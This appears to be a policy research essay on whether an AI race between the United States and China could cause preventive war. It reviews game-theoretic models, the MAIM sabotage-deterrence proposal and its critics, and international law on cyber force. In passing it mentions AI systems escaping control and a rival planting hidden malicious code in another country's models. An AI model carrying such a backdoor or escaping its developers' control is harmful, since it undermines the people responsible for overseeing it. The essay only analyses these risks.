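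The finding has limits, since a state that could destroy a program every time, with almost no expense or risk, would discourage rivals from building one. The danger arises in the middle range, where sabotage is effective enough for the rival to expect it but not effective enough to make the program pointless. Sabotage of AI programs seems likely to fall in that range. A government that advertised its ability to disrupt training runs might convince its rival that disruption was the worst it had to fear, and the rival could respond by building more data centers than it needed.

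### Limited conflict as a source of trust

The models above mostly omit doubts about the rising state's intentions. In practice, a declining state wants to know whether its rival is hostile, but a hostile rival has good reason to act friendly until it is strong. If the declining state can only trust or fight, it can learn little from friendly behavior.

*Hedging for Better Bets* modeled a declining state that moderately contains its rival while waiting to learn more about the rival's intentions. Containment reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to be friendly, so fewer hostile rivals pretend, and continued cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions.

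Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There*, presented at a 2025 conference, extends the idea to a rival that controls its own rise. The rising state knows how far its aims agree with the other side's. It chooses how hard to push against the status quo, and that choice also determines how much stronger it becomes. The declining state's possible responses range from doing nothing, through hassling, to full war. In their model, the availability of limited responses rules out war and lets a well-meaning state prove its intentions by holding back. This contradicts a common view that uncertainty often leads states into mistaken wars against harmless rivals.

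The result depends on restraint that the other side can see and that predicts later behavior. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two obstacles to this in a hypothetical case where the United States promises never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. First, current US behavior may be a poor guide to how the country would act with vastly more power, since an aggressive government could keep its promise until it no longer had to. Second, US aims could change, through an election or because power is tempting.

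Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be difficult to make if the adversary is certain that America alone will get such power, though a large policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. Less is needed if the adversary doubts that AI can give anyone such dominance, that America will get it, or that America would abuse it. In the worked example, suppose the declining state thinks its probability of winning is equally likely to fall to 0.4 or stay at 0.8. Peace is then worth up to 1.5, the same as war, and any further doubt favors peace.

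Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as its capabilities. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of attack before one state reaches superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would raise or lower that risk, and Patell and Guest place Burdette among the writers who consider such a war least likely. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, inferred from this RAND research that teaching officials how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack.

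### RAND's game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which Philip Root wrote for RAND, models the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. In such a game, a player does best by harming a partner who cooperates, next best if both cooperate, worse if both do harm, and worst if it alone cooperates.

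The values 3, 2, 1 and 0 illustrate the order of those outcomes, though they are not Root's figures. Sabotage earns a state 3 instead of 2 if its rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Each state therefore chooses sabotage no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. In Root's game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome that self-interest leads to.

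Root then added features of the real contest. Three of them made the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of striking first. The effect of repeated play is surprising because players who meet again can usually punish betrayal and so learn to cooperate. Fearon's article suggests why repetition might not help here. He compared states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Neither can safely turn his back, because he might not survive a betrayal to punish it.

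When Root included the accumulating shared risks of misuse, AI escaping control and AI spreading to others, cooperation could become worthwhile. With the illustrative values, a state would stop sabotaging once sabotage added more than 1 to its own expected losses.

RAND's earlier model supports the point about shared danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose between normal and accelerated development, with no option of sabotage. Both accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, and cooperation becomes more stable as those risks grow. They assumed that the loser still gains something from the winner's AI, which leaves out the fear of subjugation that would drive a preventive war.

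*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing to find the level of cost at which a pause serves each state's own interest. The size of the lead also matters, because the leader can safely pause while the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

Root's basic game and Schram's first model judge sabotage differently because they compare it with different alternatives. Sabotage is wasteful in Root's game, where the players would do better by cooperating, but it is an improvement in Schram's model, where they would otherwise be at war. Which model fits Washington and Beijing depends on whether a cooperative deal on AI is available and whether either side would fight without one. At present neither government seems close to war over AI, so Root's comparison is more relevant. That could change if one of them came to believe that the other was about to gain a permanent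 lead.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

In Schram's 2020 model, the rival sees exactly how much the rising state has invested. Schram defended this assumption by noting that Israel and the United States knew enough about the Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear programs to choose targets. Outsiders cannot measure AI capability so easily. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles.

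Poor information can also favor war by leaving a state unsure whether its own sabotage has worked, even though doubt about the rival's success favors peace. Suppose the declining state in the worked example thinks its hassling is equally likely to have left its later chance at 0.7 or at 0.5. Peace is then worth at most 1.45 to it, so it fights, even though the hassling may have worked.

The speed of the rise also matters. Hassling takes time to work, and concessions can make up for a small loss of power more easily than a large one. Without hassling, the declining state in the example would accept a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 but not a bigger one. AI progress has so far been fast but continuous, which suits the models. Rendall and colleagues warn that if AI systems began to improve their own successors, one state might gain a decisive advantage very quickly. A rival that saw this coming would have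 little use for slow sabotage, and one that did not would have no reason to attack beforehand.

The shift in power might also be smaller than either side expects. Fearon himself is skeptical that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report that he argued, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the side losing power could still make any war ruinous, and the commitment problem would be much milder. Rendall and colleagues reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

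The assumption that fits AI competition worst is that each state acts as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledged that he had set aside cases in which leaders gain from a war while others suffer from it. Private companies do most AI development, and an American president could not simply order them to slow down. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it appears to, since governments buy from these companies and rivals may assume that the two work together. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power. But if Beijing regards a company's project as Washington's, it may also hold Washington responsible for a decision that no official made.

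These models also treat the saboteur as a single actor, and hassling in them never starts a war by accident. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) allows for accidents in conventional fighting between nuclear powers, where soldiers misread maps, warning systems fail and units go further than their leaders want. Longer fighting creates more chances for such errors, so a quick, one-sided operation may be safer than a restrained one that drags on. If the same holds for sabotage, a campaign that has to continue for years to keep a rival's AI program behind would carry a risk of accidental war that the simple models leave out.

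## The argument over deterring AI projects by sabotage

The best-known plan for keeping the AI race peaceful relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They predicted that states would sabotage a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter such bids. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, at the time.

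### What the proposal assumes and recommends

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the fullest defense of the reasoning. It argues that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, that state could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might find a way to disarm even a nuclear power. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait to see how it turned out.

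Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could sabotage an AI project. The largest data centers are hard to bury because they take up so much space and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI now, but a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

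MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and its supporters often combine the two. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that sabotage will become the default and also urges Washington to make the threat clear. Someone could accept the forecast and still reject the advice. In Root's game for RAND, for instance, mutual sabotage is the basic outcome, though both players would do better without it.

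The advice consists of measures to make the threat safer:

- Rivals should discuss which AI projects they would sabotage and how they would respond at each stage.
- They should develop cyberattacks that can disable a project, so that they don't have to use missiles.
- They should build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They should learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.
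- They should open their projects to some inspection, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues described an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, added several steps, including nuclear ones, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The last two columns below are estimates, and they assume that the attacker and victim are the United States and China, in either order.

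| Step | Example | Can the attacker deny it? | Would the victim probably treat it as war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents steal training plans | Yes | No |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts training data | Yes, while it passes for a fault | No |
| Unattributed physical damage | Hired criminals cut fiber-optic cables | It can deny its own role | Probably not, unless people die |
| Overt cyberattack | Hackers shut down cooling or a power plant | It can deny its own role for a time | Perhaps, if the damage spreads |
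| Missile strike | Missiles destroy a data center | No | Yes |
| High-altitude nuclear burst | An electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics across the country | No | Yes |

An attacker loses deniability in two stages, first when the victim realizes it was attacked and then when it can prove who did it. A corrupted training run may produce only a disappointing model, which the developer could blame on its own engineers. If the cooling failed in several buildings at once, the owner would know that somebody had attacked it but might need weeks to prove who. A missile launched from another country would reveal both the attack and its source within minutes.

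A missile strike would most clearly cross the threshold of war, but a cyberattack could cross it first. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack meant to cut power to a data center might also black out a hospital.

Delaney's list also includes repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers, which he ranks as less severe than missile strikes. That ranking is doubtful, because an American president might find it easier to show restraint after a missile strike on an empty building in the desert than after the murders of several scientists.

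### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff behind Snyder's paradox. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make MAD work and checked MAIM against them. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. They judged that MAIM lacks these three conditions and that governments do not yet share an understanding of how it would work. They were unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive, retaliation would succeed, and states could keep control of the technology.

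Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. The saboteur acts when it sees a threatening project, before being attacked itself, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The builder also does not need to know who the saboteur would be, because it has less reason to start a project if it expects somebody to ruin it.

A formal model shows how much this difference matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the condition under which a nuclear state would be indifferent between striking first and waiting:

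V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the minimum value a successful first strike must have to justify launching it, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a fixed cost. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. V* is then about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 910 if the chance is 10 percent. A secure second-strike force makes π tiny, so very few gains would justify a first strike, and waiting is safe.

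In the model's AI race, waiting is dangerous for the follower. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower completely and leaves it unable to retaliate, and both suffer if the leader loses control of its system. The follower therefore has a strong reason to act early. This supports the forecast that states would attempt sabotage, but it also suggests that an AI race would be less stable than the Cold War.

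The result depends on complete domination, which Delaney and Fearon both doubt. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an incomplete attack might leave dozens of warheads intact. The follower would then still have a second strike, and the race would look much more like the nuclear case.

The reply about attribution is only partly convincing. An anonymous saboteur can make a project likely to fail, which may discourage the builder. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to signal that the builder has crossed a line, and a saboteur that wants the builder to understand the signal gives up much of its deniability.

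### Can rivals see enough?

A state can sabotage a bid for dominance only if it notices the bid in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gave four reasons to doubt that it would.

Counting a rival's chips and data centers is an incomplete way to monitor its AI progress because the counts miss better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which had needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Research is spread over many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States alone. Spying is also provocative, since an agent monitoring a rival's progress can steal the secrets needed to catch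 up.

Arnold described two possible errors. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had won. A government that feared the second error more would lean toward attacking on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but attribute the danger to the race itself, which would frighten rivals even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also think there would be time to react, because in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it could take days or weeks. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

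Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but this does not settle whether MAIM increases or reduces it. A developer that expects sabotage has a new reason to hide its work and to spread false information about how advanced it is. Inspections would reduce the danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will accept inspections only if they fear the alternative. For this to work, the threat of sabotage must lead governments to accept inspections before they resort to secrecy.

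### When to strike, and who is the aggressor

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) saw no obvious moment at which sabotage would be justified. Mazarr later restated their worry in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

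Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the start of a recursion is a usable red line. They think a huge fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help would clearly warrant disruption. They also argued that vague lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney similarly argues that uncertainty restrains Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

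AI differs from these examples because a country that wants it for its economy and army has to work close to the frontier all the time, whereas Russia can easily keep its aircraft well away from NATO airspace. AI systems already assist with AI research, and a company could hand over more of the work each month without starting anything it would call a recursion. If the line were vague, the developer would have to guess how far it could go, and officials on the other side would probably disagree about where the line was.

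The RAND critics also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals act in self-defense. They argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate response. They concede that few people see it this way yet, but expect norms to adapt, as they did to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

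The argument has some force if the bid is real and its success would be irreversible. But treating an AI project as an attack would move the threshold of war from sabotaging the project to building it. A government that accepted this reasoning could justify open war as well as a quiet cyberattack because of what it feared a data center might produce. The United States would be exposed first because it leads in AI, and it would have to accept that China might reasonably regard an American company's research as an attack.

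### Would sabotage work, and would it deter?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined developer, because the developer could rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. The RAND critics think that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The scale of attack needed depends on the saboteur's goal. A few intrusions might be enough to delay one very large training run, because computing for frontier models is still concentrated, but destroying an entire national AI industry would take a war. Delaney also notes that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or merely claim that it had. The American military might then hesitate to trust its own systems, which would deprive it of much of the advantage it was seeking.

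Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. According to the RAND critics, a state that stops its own program loses about as much as a state whose rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 to the builder, the project costs 1, and stopping is worth nothing. If sabotage ruins the project and does no other harm, racing is the better choice unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of working. If the saboteur can also inflict a loss of 10, that threshold falls to 45 percent. A saboteur that is not almost certain to succeed therefore has to threaten something besides the AI project, and such threats bring both states closer to war.

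Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the race. The builder would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals tied their threats specifically to a recursion, the builder might choose slower and safer methods. The example above also undervalues stopping. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing partly because deterrence slows both sides, and a state whose rival has also slowed down no longer has to fear coming second.

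A state building AI can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect its data centers and conceal its progress. China might then decide that possible American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. They admit that this strategy is dangerous. Its promise of retaliation also has the weakness that Snyder identified in nuclear threats generally, because China might not believe that the United States would risk its own cities over a ruined training run.

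### Why beliefs matter so much

Burdette and Demelash studied the wider question of when a state would attack to stop a shift in power caused by AGI. Clark quotes the four variables in their framework:

- The expected shift in power matters most when it is large, fast and lasting. If armies and industries take years to adopt new AI, a state that falls behind has time to catch up.
- The effectiveness of an attack depends on whether it would really prevent the shift or only postpone it for a few months.
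- The costs include retaliation and the danger of a general war.
- Leaders also consider whether conflict is inevitable. A state that expects a stronger rival to attack it, or to make extreme demands, has less to lose by fighting now.

All four variables are predictions, and intelligence about a rival's data centers can only partly settle any of them. Two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same satellite photographs if one expected explosive growth from AGI and the other expected something more like the spread of electricity. Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders expect rapid change, decisive military advantages and a durable benefit from being first. Such leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they also believed they could avoid a general war.

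Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The retitled version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits poorly with MAIM, whose defenders mostly worry about an attack by the state that is behind. A plausible reason for the finding is that a state with a monopoly can already see what AGI does and may think its new strength will protect it, while a state that is behind has to take a large risk based on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger could be greater in the months after one state develops AGI than in the months before.

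Supporting MAIM by making Chinese officials more worried about an American superintelligence project could backfire. Delaney lists this among the policies that would follow if deterrence requires China to take superintelligence seriously, but in Burdette and Demelash's framework, the same worry makes preventive attack more likely.

Western writers have produced most of the published debate about MAIM, and much of what they write about China is inference. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden moment of strategic defeat. Delaney adds that influential figures in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Beijing is unlikely to sabotage an American project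 soon, but it might recognize a breakthrough late and have to react in a hurry. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that nuclear powers would fight a preventive war over AI, but think it more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Delaney broke the forecast into three premises and gave his own probability for each, assuming that the United States is ahead. He put a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. He put a 60 percent chance on China, if it expected this, sabotaging the American program badly enough to delay it by six months. He put a 60 percent chance on the United States responding to such sabotage by backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives the whole forecast a probability of about 25 percent.

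Delaney describes 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but it is the chance that sabotage happens and America then gives way. By his own definitions, the chance of the delay is 42 percent, because his first two premises are enough to produce it. His breakdown also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone works and no sabotage is needed.

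The prediction that states will sabotage rival AI projects depends mainly on how large a gap in power they expect. If China thinks it can stay close behind the United States, through its own research or by stealing American models, it has little reason to risk sabotage. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts this point and even counts theft as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap.

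Whether MAIM would bring stability depends on how the United States responds, and this is the part of the argument with the weakest evidence. Delaney thinks the public would rather avoid nuclear war than achieve dominance, and that China would probably offer to slow its own program in return. But an administration might see concessions as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through, so Washington could mistake a real threat for a bluff. A critic can accept everything MAIM's supporters say about the motive for sabotage and still reject the proposal because the American response is so uncertain.

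To assess whether the proposal is desirable, Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Someone who thinks AI developers need many more years to learn how to control superintelligence may accept some risk of war to get a slowdown, but may not if they think developers will manage without the extra time or if they strongly prefer a future led by America.

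### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so a state might be far ahead in programming but not in biology or strategy. People would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no single moment would give anyone complete dominance, and the more pressing dangers are terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape control.

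Mazarr's plan has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and on accidents and misuse. It would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disable by dispersing and defending data centers, improving cybersecurity and preparing to operate through disruptions. Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other with a first strike, because MAIM depends on each side remaining able to strike first.

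RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar case. Karl Mueller was one of the three critics of MAIM in 2025. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow AI development, as export controls are meant to do in China. Its advantage is that it does not depend on predicting how AGI will arrive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds the economic argument that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

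These proposals also have weaknesses. A promise not to attack is subject to the commitment problem, especially if one side suddenly pulls ahead. Mazarr expects gradual progress, which is reasonable given the record so far, but he acknowledges that a single sharp threshold could change how both governments behave. Resilience also gives a lagging state no way to stop its rival.

The two camps disagree most directly about whether to fortify data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic, and they would treat a rival's fortifications as evidence of hostile intent. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened sites because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting.

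Partly protecting AI projects from attack could be more dangerous than protecting them fully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity alone would remove the mildest options and leave the most violent one. Also dispersing projects across many sites would weaken the case for missile strikes, but construction takes years, and a rival that already feared a breakthrough would have a reason to strike before the work was finished. Fortification is therefore safest if it starts while neither government expects a breakthrough soon.

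## Where international law draws the line

Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotaging a rival's AI project as self-defense. Under international law, states have a right to self-defense only if they meet certain conditions, most of which come from two articles of the UN Charter of 1945 and from court judgments about mines, missiles and rebel armies.

### Two articles and the gap between them

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. The Charter defines neither "force" nor "armed attack", so it is unclear whether the two terms cover the same conduct.

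In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that not every illegal use of force gives rise to a right of self-defense. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. Washington said it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The court rejected this defense and distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms, which are illegal but do not give rise to that right.

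Whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects". A state that sends an armed band across a border commits an armed attack only if the same operation by regular troops would have been more than a "mere frontier incident". The court held that arming and training rebels can be a use of force but is not an armed attack. Funding them is not in itself a use of force, though it is still unlawful intervention in another state's affairs.

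A state can therefore suffer illegal force and have no right of self-defense. The United States has long rejected this result. Koh (2012), then the State Department's legal adviser, said in his speech *International Law in Cyberspace* that the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force, as long as the response is necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) write in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that no other state has publicly taken this position on cyber operations.

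The gap keeps a border skirmish from justifying a war, but it also lets an attacker judge how much force it can use without facing a lawful forcible reply. The American view removes the gap and relies on proportionality to keep responses small. But if American sabotage of a Chinese data center amounted to even a minor use of force, Beijing could cite Washington's own doctrine to justify a forcible response.

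### Proof, and adding small attacks together

The court returned to the subject in a case about Iranian oil platforms. In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six of the crew. Three days later the US Navy destroyed one Iranian platform and badly damaged another. In April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors. The navy responded with a much larger operation, attacking more platforms and destroying two Iranian frigates.

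The International Court of Justice (2003) held that neither response was lawful self-defense because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. Its satellite pictures of the supposed launch site were not clear enough, and its witness had seen a missile pass overhead but not its launch. Mines found near the warship had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, which the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines.

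This standard is hard for a victim of covert sabotage to meet. If an intelligence agency were 80 percent sure that China had entered an American company's network, that might be enough for the president but not for a court. Koh acknowledged that attribution in cyberspace is as much a technical and political problem as a legal one.

The United States had also argued that the missile was the latest in a series of Iranian attacks. The court answered that the incidents did not amount to an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". In the Nicaragua case, it had asked whether some border raids might be an armed attack "singly or collectively", but had too little information to decide. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret these phrases. The court seems to have accepted that small attacks might add up to an armed attack, but it has never found a series that did.

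Supporters of adding up small incidents argue that an aggressor could otherwise use salami tactics indefinitely. Opponents argue that a government could save up old grievances and then use a trivial incident as a pretext for war. For cyber operations, opinion has moved toward adding incidents up, and France, Singapore and NATO all accept this in principle. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, the incidents must usually be related and come from the same attacker or from attackers acting together.

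Adding incidents together may not help the victim of a long campaign against AI projects show that the campaign counts as force. Ten ruined training runs are a bigger loss than one, but if a ruined training run is not the kind of harm that counts as force, ten may not be either.

### Why sanctions are generally not force

American limits on chip sales have probably harmed China's AI industry more than any known act of sabotage, but few lawyers would call them a use of force. Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of economic relations among measures "not involving the use of armed force". The preamble also uses the phrase "armed force", though Article 2(4) refers only to "force".

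The drafting history also suggests that the ban on force in Article 2(4) does not cover economic coercion. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic measures, but the other delegations voted the proposal down. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court found that US economic measures against Nicaragua did not breach even the rule against intervention, which has a lower threshold. The United States had ended its aid to the country, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and finally imposed a trade embargo.

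A minority, which has included many developing countries and the former Soviet bloc, has argued that severe enough economic pressure can be force, because Article 2(4) protects a state's "political independence" and an embargo can threaten that as seriously as a small raid can. These states won some support in resolutions, such as one in 1972 in which the Organization of American States reaffirmed a duty not to use economic measures to coerce another state. But that resolution concerned intervention, not force. The majority has the stronger legal argument because the drafters considered and rejected the wider rule. That rule would also turn many trade disputes into alleged breaches of the ban on force.

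How a state enforces a trade restriction can affect whether it counts as a use of force. The United States may refuse to sell chips to China, but using its navy to stop foreign ships from carrying chips there would be much harder to describe as economic policy. Article 42 of the UN Charter lists blockades among the operations of armed forces.

### Scale and effects in cyberspace

After the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, government lawyers could not readily say whether Russia had used force. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn brought together experts to work out how existing law applied. Their *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013, followed by a second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. The manual is not legally binding, but many governments have adopted its reasoning.

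The experts took the phrase "scale and effects", which the court had used for armed attacks, and applied it to the use of force as well. A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Koh's examples were hacking that causes a nuclear meltdown, opens a dam above a town or makes aircraft crash. The comparison is much less helpful when an operation causes no physical damage or injury.

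For such cases the experts built on a list of factors that Michael Schmitt, the manual's general editor, had proposed in 1999. The main ones are:

- severity, meaning how much harm the operation does;
- immediacy, or how soon the harm follows;
- directness, or how closely the harm is tied to the operation;
- invasiveness, or how far the operation penetrates protected systems;
- measurability, or how well anyone can count the effects;
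- military character, meaning any link to military operations;
- state involvement;
- presumptive legitimacy, which favors acts that international law does not generally forbid, such as propaganda or economic pressure.

Severity is the only factor that can by itself decide whether an operation counts as force. A brief denial-of-service attack, which floods a website until it stops responding, would be unlikely to count as force, however invasive it was. The list does not give the factors weights or set a passing score. The experts meant it to describe what governments would probably consider, so applying it in hard cases means predicting how other governments will react.

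Some governments also consider effects other than physical harm. Ireland, Italy and Singapore accept that an attack that disables important infrastructure can be an armed attack even if it causes no physical damage. The Netherlands and Denmark do not rule out that a cyber operation's economic effects could make it a use of force, and Norway says that sabotage of a country's banking system may be a use of force.

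France takes the broadest view. Its armed forces ministry said in 2019, in a document that CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* reproduces, that France may treat a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force, for instance if it penetrates military systems in order to weaken French defenses. Paying people to carry out cyberattacks on France could also count as force, though the court had held in 1986 that paying rebels did not. The ministry also said that a cyberattack causing "considerable physical or economic damage" could be an armed attack.

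These are statements about what a government might do. France itself observed in 2019 that no state had yet described a cyberattack it suffered as an armed attack. The Netherlands has cautioned that there is no international consensus on calling a cyberattack an armed attack if it causes no deaths or physical damage.

### Countermeasures

If the harm falls short of an armed attack, the victim state still has lawful ways to respond. It can always use retorsion, which means unfriendly but legal steps such as expelling diplomats or restricting trade. It can also take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but are lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. For example, a government might disable the foreign servers from which a cyberattack came.

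The French position sets out the usual conditions for countermeasures. Only the victim state may take them, and they must not involve force. They must be proportionate to the injury and aim to make the other state meet its obligations, not to punish it. The victim should normally warn the other state first, but may skip the warning in an urgent case.

Two of these conditions are less settled than they look. The court ruled in 1986 that third states may not use force in response to anything less than an armed attack, but it did not fully settle what the victim itself may do. Estonia argued in 2019 that states should be able to take nonviolent countermeasures on a victim's behalf, which France rejects. This dispute matters most to small countries, which may not be able to respond to a major power's hackers alone.

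Countermeasures also require an earlier illegal act by the state they target. If the victim blames the wrong state, its own response is illegal. Cyber espionage is a difficult case because governments disagree about when an intrusion breaks the law. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that remote cyber operations in another country are not automatically unlawful, particularly if they have little or no effect there (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). France regards any cyberattack on its systems as a breach of its sovereignty. The Tallinn experts took a position between these two and could agree only that physical damage, injury or a fairly permanent loss of function would breach sovereignty, according to Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber*.

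### Self-defense against a project that has attacked nobody
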